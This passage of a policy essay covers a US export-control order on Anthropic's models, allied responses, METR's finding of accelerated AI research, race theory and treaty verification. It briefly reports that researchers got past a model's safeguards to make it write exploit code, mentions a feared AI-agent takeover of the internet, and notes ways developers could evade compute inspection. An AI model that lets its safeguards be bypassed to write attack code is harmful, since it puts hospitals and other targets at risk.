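The government's case starts from Anthropic's own warnings, made over months, that models of this class could endanger the public. Since Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, Fable's safeguards were all that kept millions of customers from a very powerful hacking tool. Officials believed they had proof that someone could get past those safeguards, and their own experts agreed. A senior White House official told Politico, in remarks relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the controls were "a last resort" after officials had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

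David Sacks, who supported the order, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. He denied any connection with the company's quarrel with the Pentagon, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reports a worry that an organisation linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Helberg told reporters that a careful release also protected America's friends from attack (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026)). This is a fair point, because a wave of automated hacking would harm a hospital in Lyon whether or not it was a customer.

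Anthropic replied that the technique gave users nothing dangerous that they couldn't get elsewhere. The company tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found they could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and the US government had the report and could repeat the tests.

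*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) adds that the order did not apply to GPT-5.5. In a British government test, that model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten. The article concludes that controls suit heavy, scarce things such as chipmaking machines, but not models, which are files that anyone can copy in seconds. Open-weight models can be copied that way, but Fable ran on computers Anthropic controlled, and the company immediately withdrew it worldwide. The order was very effective at denying people Fable but much less effective at denying them the ability to find software flaws.

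The dispute was also about what counts as dangerous. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards. Under the narrower one, which was roughly Anthropic's position, a government can restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary could already do. Under the broader one, it can restrict any model with a sensitive ability, regardless of what else is available. The broader standard is easier to apply, and there is a serious argument for it, since nobody can take back a capability that has spread. But it could cover nearly every frontier model. Officials never announced which standard they were using.

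The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of how serious the bypass was. But officials didn't have most of that evidence on June 12, and waiting for it would have meant leaving the model online over a weekend while they believed its safeguards had failed. Their choice of remedy is harder to justify. If the safeguards had failed, American criminals could exploit the failure as easily as foreign ones. The order singled out foreigners because officials used export law, the quickest tool available, which deals with transfers to foreigners. That choice also left an allied government worse off than an approved American company when the restrictions loosened.

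It isn't clear that export law applies. A Harvard Law Review analysis, cited in Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), points out that when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension unprecedented. In a June 18 letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress questioned Lutnick about this new use of his authority. Five days later Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government, alleging that it had exceeded its powers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

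Observers still disagree about the real motive. Froman (2026), in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, lists three theories: the bypass, the Pentagon dispute, and Anthropic's decision to give a South Korean telecoms company a powerful version of the model without White House permission. This uncertainty is a problem for allies, because a government that doesn't know why it lost access can't tell what would prevent that from happening again. Rasser wants Congress to create a security review agency with fixed procedures and a way to recognise allies' reviews. Froman also thinks the United States needs a proper legal framework, but expects one to take a long time to build.

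### Joining while shut out

On June 25, while both models were still off, Helberg hosted a Pax Silica summit in Washington. He told the delegates that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". A State Department representative said that American dominance and the protection of critical technology were compatible, and that the coalition was based on that understanding.

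The European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica that same week. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere explains that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, use American technology where possible and "build around" the rest. This was sensible, because joining required almost nothing of them and might help with minerals and factories, while staying out wouldn't have restored access to the models. Their signatures are therefore poor evidence that allies trusted Washington.

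Allies asked for better treatment. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. He later said the EU was looking forward to more talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos, and could use an OpenAI cybersecurity model in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help set controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". Neither official could cite a rule that Washington had broken, because Pax Silica has no rules on access.

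European researchers agreed that the shutdown was a warning but disagreed on how to respond. In statements reported by The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models, chip design and efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't build a competitor to Mythos. He would instead secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen pointed to Europe's lack of large data centres and electricity, and said the French company Mistral had fallen far behind.

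Röttger's proposal is probably faster, but it would have given limited protection in June because a contract with Anthropic couldn't have overridden an order from the US government. Protection would depend mostly on the threat over trade, which Europe would have to be willing to carry out against a country it relies on for defence. Building a model would take much longer, but even a somewhat weaker one would keep essential services running during a shutdown and improve Europe's position in negotiations.

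Europe has built little so far. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and Inria, a French public research institute for computer science, planned a joint centre that would start setting up offices in July and begin operating by the fourth quarter, according to DW. In a plan on cybersecurity and AI published on July 7, the European Commission acknowledged that the most advanced models mostly come from outside the EU and that opaque decisions often determine who can use them (Tech Policy Press). The European Parliament had already replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant (Fortune, 2026), so the June order strengthened an existing move away from American technology.

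According to Froman, other countries are left to choose between American models they could lose at any time and domestic or open-weight ones, mostly Chinese, that are a step behind. If enough countries choose the latter, the order will have worked against Washington's aim of making American AI the world's standard.

### How much the leader's word has been worth

The United States' partners have kept their policies steadier than the United States has. Japan and the Netherlands adopted the export controls Washington asked for in 2023, and the Dutch added more in 2024 and 2025. The main reason may be American leverage rather than loyalty, since ASML's machines contain American parts and Washington could try to apply its own law if the Netherlands relaxed its rules. In under two years, the United States abandoned one major chip rule, suspended another, reopened some sales to China, reversed its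 advice on rented computing, and cut off and then restored access to two AI models.

The reasons varied. A new president disliked the old one's rule, a trade truce needed concessions, and officials panicked about a security flaw and then accepted a repair. The Commerce Department announced that it had written the limits on rented computing at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed. None of this required bad faith towards allies, who had no role in the decisions and no agreement that obliged anyone to consult them.

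American policy has been more consistent on the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines. China still can't buy ASML's best machines, and at the Shenzhen summit in November Trump appeared to distinguish the most sophisticated chips from the less advanced ones he is willing to sell (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Since 2022, a partner country could have predicted that Washington would try to stay well ahead of China, but not whether its own companies would be favoured, limited or exempt in a given year.

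The record so far is thin evidence of how such a coalition would behave in a crisis. The chip controls are four years old, and Pax Silica is almost one. Only two American administrations have run the controls, and only one has restricted access to a finished model, which it did for 18 days. No member is known to have left Pax Silica, but Washington has not yet used it to demand large sacrifices. An early test will come in Singapore, where data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain American licences. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) lists no exception for countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration.

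## What speed and secrecy change compared with earlier technologies

Before a government holds back, joins a coalition or signs a treaty, it has to judge how far its rivals have got. This was hard long before AI. On September 20, 1949, 22 days after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a CIA memo repeated the American estimate that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953.

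### The bomb that American analysts missed

Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, cites the September memo, but Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) dates the last projection of mid-1953 to August 24, five days before the test. The September date seems right, because Burr gives the memo's number and the page where a published collection reprints it. The CIA's October 25 follow-up, *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), has the same title as the memo.

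The estimate became less accurate as analysts revised it. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most likely. According to Steury, they relied mainly on prewar surveys of Soviet uranium ore, which seemed to be hard scientific data. An informant reported that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Nobody needed that much pure calcium except to extract uranium metal, but the analysts gave more weight to the ore surveys. They also based their timetable on the American project, ignoring what Soviet scientists had learned from spies and from knowing that a bomb could work.

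The United States discovered the Soviet atomic bomb by detecting fallout from its test in 1949. On September 3 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive dust on special filters. The monitoring system had been running routinely only since the spring, and its 111 earlier alarms had all had natural causes, such as earthquakes. Laboratories then analysed more air and some rainwater. Within three weeks the United States knew that the bomb contained plutonium, and it knew the date of the test to within a few days. By October the CIA could also infer that a Soviet reactor must have been running since about October 1948, almost a year before the test.

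The United States still had time to respond. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and didn't produce them in quantity until 1953.

The time between a first success and large-scale use may be much shorter for AI than for earlier technologies, because a developer can copy a finished model onto every chip it can spare. A developer can also train a model, deploy it and use it to build the next one inside the company, without doing anything as conspicuous as a nuclear test.

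### A doubled pace that outsiders could not see

With Anthropic's permission, METR studied the company's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed about 15 members of staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

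The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR treated these quick polls as very weak evidence.

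Much of the acceleration was invisible from outside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October and was using them internally. Anthropic had earlier estimated the speed-up at 1.7 times, and METR's estimate was higher because it included new models that nobody outside could test. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. Even well-informed people underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

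METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A foreign intelligence service that judged American progress by counting chips would therefore have missed the acceleration, much as the CIA erred by measuring uranium ore.

The public still can't check the finding. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. But McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration could give others "a roadmap". This worry is reasonable, but it also serves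 Anthropic's interest in protecting its trade secrets.

The American government could get the missing evidence through a congressional subpoena, which the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested and Mowshowitz supports. Other governments, including allies whose security depends on the same models, have no such power. The published report may be the worst combination for Beijing, since it reveals that an American company has doubled its pace but gives no way to check why or judge how long the faster pace will last. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

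METR also remained uncertain despite its deep access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November, nearly four months later. A treaty that required governments to act when a developer crossed such a threshold would face the same uncertainty and delay, with less cooperative developers.

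### When a rival has to guess

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in weapons, which its rivals may not see. The theory of preventive war usually starts instead from a decline that everyone can see coming. If rivals could see the investment perfectly, the state would know that an attack would follow and wouldn't invest, so there would be peace. If the state can hide the investment, it may hope to present its rivals with a finished weapon, as Stalin did with the bomb. Because its rivals know this, they may attack without conclusive evidence.

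Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the leader is close to dominance, and then sees a warning sign, such as the leader's best researchers no longer publishing. If this sign appears 70 percent of the time when the leader is close and 30 percent of the time when it isn't, the rival should raise its estimate to 37 percent. The table shows this result for 100 such cases, along with the result for a more reliable sign.

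| Out of 100 cases | Weak sign (70% if true, 30% if false) | Strong sign (90% if true, 5% if false) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is close and the sign appears | 14 | 18 |
| Leader isn't close but the sign appears | 24 | 4 |
| Leader is close and the rival sees nothing | 6 | 2 |
| Share of attacks that would be mistaken | 63% | 18% |

A rival would attack in response to the weak sign only if it expected the other side's dominance to hurt it almost three times as much as the war would. Between nuclear powers, even the strong sign might not be enough to prompt an attack.

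Better evidence also gives the leader more reason to hold back. Suppose that reaching dominance in secret is worth 3 to the leader, that an attack is worth −1 and stops the attempt, and that the rival attacks whenever the sign appears. With the weak sign, a secret attempt is worth 0.2 on average and holding back is worth −0.3, because the rival may attack anyway, so the leader makes the attempt. With the strong sign, an attempt is worth −0.6 and holding back is worth −0.05, so the leader holds back.

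Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that isn't arming. Fear of an effective attack deters most real attempts to arm, so false alarms make up a larger share of the warning signs that remain. If 5 percent of leaders tried to arm instead of 20 percent, 89 percent of attacks prompted by the weak sign would be mistaken.

The article's main case is Iraq in 2003. The political scientist David Lake, replying on the blog Duck of Minerva, points to the delay between investing in a weapon and being able to use it, which gives the other side time to attack. In AI this delay could be short, so a rival that waits for clear evidence might wait too long. That gives it a reason to act on weaker evidence or to give up on attacking.

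Uncertainty about future power can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. It finds that the commitment problem still causes wars, but that models that leave out this uncertainty predict too many. The United States did not attack when it discovered the Soviet atomic bomb, although it had far more bombs and was badly surprised.

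### Why knowing more can make a race worse

Some models of technology races suggest reasons against everyone publishing more about their progress, despite the apparent case for it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) describes developers who can each gain speed by giving up safety. A developer's score is its ability minus the safety it chooses, and the highest score wins. The less safety the winner chose, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

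Suppose two developers could each have any ability between 0 and 1, and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If each knows both abilities, the one behind will cut safety whenever that lets it win, so the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level no higher than its lead. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent.

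The risk varies widely around this average. A leader that knows it is 0.8 ahead can keep the risk down to 20 percent, while two developers who learn they are nearly tied give up almost all safety. In this version, information reduces the danger only when the lead is larger than 0.5, as it is in a quarter of races. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, finds the same two opposing effects in a more general model. Developers can compete less hard when they learn that they are far apart, but they compete harder when they learn that they are close. Public AI models are only months apart, which is a reason to worry about the second effect.

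Stalin, for example, wanted to keep the Soviet atomic bomb secret partly to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own programme. The US discovery of the bomb helped lead to NSC 68, a 1950 government report that called for a huge increase in military spending.

These models and *Known Unknowns* mostly concern different dangers. Debs and Monteiro explain mistaken wars, where a rival deciding whether to attack wants to know if the leader is making a bid for dominance. Armstrong and colleagues explain accidents caused by haste, where a developer deciding how much testing to skip wants to know how close the others are. An inspector could confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed limit without publishing its latest scores. This would help prevent mistaken wars and do little to encourage haste.

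Armstrong and colleagues also assume that nobody can make an agreement about safety. If inspectors could confirm how much testing each side does, a close race would give both sides a reason to bargain, since neither could expect to win by much. METR's report had a headline about speed but included little that would let a rival confirm restraint.

### Treaties measured against a doubled pace

Even governments that want such an agreement need time to negotiate it. METR's estimate allows a rough comparison between that time and AI progress. If a company now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, then during 18 months of talks it would make as much progress as it used to make in three years.

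| Agreement | Length of the talks | From signature to entry into force | AI progress during the talks, in years at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | 9 months | 15 months | 1.5 |
| New START, on American and Russian nuclear weapons (2010) | 11 months | 10 months | About 2 |
| SALT I, on American and Soviet missiles (1972) | 30 months | 4 months | 5 |
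| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 years | 20 months | 6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | About 12 years | 4 years | About 24 |

The last column applies one company's pace on one kind of task to whole decades, so nobody should take the larger numbers literally. The starting dates are also debatable. New START took 11 months partly because the two governments had been inspecting each other's missiles for years, and the Montreal Protocol followed a framework convention signed in 1985. Still, the quickest talks in the table took nine months, and in September Amodei feared that a group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

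Acting alone is quick when the danger is at home, but loses this advantage when the danger is a rival's secret project. The American government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 three days after the model's release, but it could move that fast only because the company was under American law. It could not have switched off a Chinese model in three days, or even three years, without using force. This limits the argument, made by some people, that the leader must act alone because a treaty would arrive too late.

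Others conclude that governments should start building institutions now. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes some later agreements impossible to verify, because AI may start improving itself rapidly, chips may spread, and more companies may learn to make them.

A crisis can also shorten negotiations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001, as threats that led even rivals to cooperate quickly. Seventeen days after the attacks, the UN Security Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime.

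The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows that states can agree quickly when each can check the others' compliance for itself. Governments had argued about nuclear tests for almost five years, mainly over how many inspectors to let in. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished a treaty in Moscow in 11 days by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from a distance. Each side could already detect the tests that the treaty banned, using methods that had been improving since the flights of 1949.

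Preparation therefore helps most if it includes ways to check compliance. A draft treaty can go out of date, especially if it sets a fixed limit on computing, but a tested way of measuring what a data centre does would be useful under many rules. Governments can also write treaties that they can change without ratifying them again. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals already on its list by a large majority vote, and the decision binds all members. Members of an AI agreement with a similar rule could update it in months, though the strongest would have to accept being outvoted.

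### What inspectors can and cannot check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer's declared uses of computing are what it claims, and that there are no undeclared uses. Baker and colleagues considered only work that needs thousands of advanced chips for several months.

Chips in a known building are relatively easy to count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes checking each chip's unique identifier, then comparing the site's electricity use with what that number of chips should need. A large difference would suggest that some chips had not been counted.

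Finding unknown data centres is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But using satellite images, permits and company documents, it has identified the facilities that house only 15 percent of the total. Spy agencies can presumably do better, but large cooling systems distinguish data centres from other buildings, and smaller sites need less cooling. The lower a treaty sets its limit, the larger the number of ordinary-looking buildings inspectors would have to consider. If governments controlled every new chip from the factory onward, they would need to make this search only once, when the agreement began.

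It is even harder to tell what the chips are doing. Large training runs use a lot of power steadily for a long time, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that inspectors can use this to estimate the amount of computing. Software can also classify a customer's work quite accurately when the customer cooperates. As of April 2026, nobody had systematically tested this method against a developer that was disguising its work, and it performed worse when a developer spread its training over several providers.

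Researchers have since made some progress. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect training hidden among the ordinary running of models, as long as the chips train in step. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could use the record as evidence of what the computers had done, without trusting a device inside every machine.

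These methods are poorly suited to the acceleration at Anthropic, most of which probably came from running finished models as research assistants. A power meter that separates training from running models would not distinguish that research from answering customers' questions. Traffic records might help, because answers to customers leave the building while a research assistant's work can stay inside, but a developer could send out meaningless data to disguise the difference. Neither method would show whether the research was making AI more dangerous or safer.

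People may be the best source of evidence about violations for now. According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work need less preparation than other methods. The success of these methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If AI does more of the research, fewer people will need to know. It will probably be possible to evade the technical methods until someone has built the devices, installed them and paid experts to try to defeat them.

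### When inspection shows too much

Better inspection instruments won't help if governments refuse to allow them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that this refusal is the main obstacle to limiting arms. An agreement needs enough inspection to show that a state is complying, but the same inspection can reveal where its forces are and how to defeat them. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they won't reach an agreement, even if both would benefit from one.

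In Iraq, one of their cases, Saddam Hussein had reason to fear that inspectors looking for forbidden weapons would also record the details and location of his other forces, since American intelligence used the UN inspections of the 1990s to eavesdrop on his security services. He protected those secrets by obstructing the inspectors, but this also made Iraq look as if it was hiding a weapons programme. The United States then fought the kind of mistaken preventive war that Debs and Monteiro describe.

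In AI, the checks that reveal least are also the ones that prove least.

| What inspectors check | How ready the method is | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips at a known site | Nearly ready | Where to aim a missile or a saboteur |
| Power use | Works for large sites | How busy the developer is, and when |
| Training or ordinary running | Early tests, easy to evade | The timing of new models |
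| What a model can do | Possible with full access | Military uses and weaknesses |
| How research is speeding up | Depends on interviews and internal data | Methods that a rival could copy |

Anthropic's redactions are a mild example of the last row. Anthropic had invited METR, a friendly evaluator, and still withheld most of the key evidence from publication. It would be very unlikely to show the same material to Chinese inspectors, and no Chinese laboratory would show its own to Americans. What inspectors might see is also unusually valuable. The description of a training method might save a competitor a year of work, whereas a photograph of a missile does not let the other side quickly build one.

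Limiting what inspectors see may help protect a developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues discuss trusted computers that would examine a developer's records and report only whether it had kept the rules, so a thief would learn little from the report. Both sides would have to vet the computers, since either could fear a hidden channel in them, and this equipment doesn't exist yet at the scale a treaty would need. The devices could also become a means of control, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that uses them.

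Other countries might do the checking instead. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that when great powers can't credibly verify each other's AI, countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India can gain influence by certifying and auditing it. Their inspectors would have less use for stolen military secrets than a rival's inspectors would. But these countries want frontier AI themselves, and Singapore now needs licences from Washington for advanced American chips. Beijing would want to know whether a Singaporean inspector would stay impartial if the United States threatened to withhold those chips.
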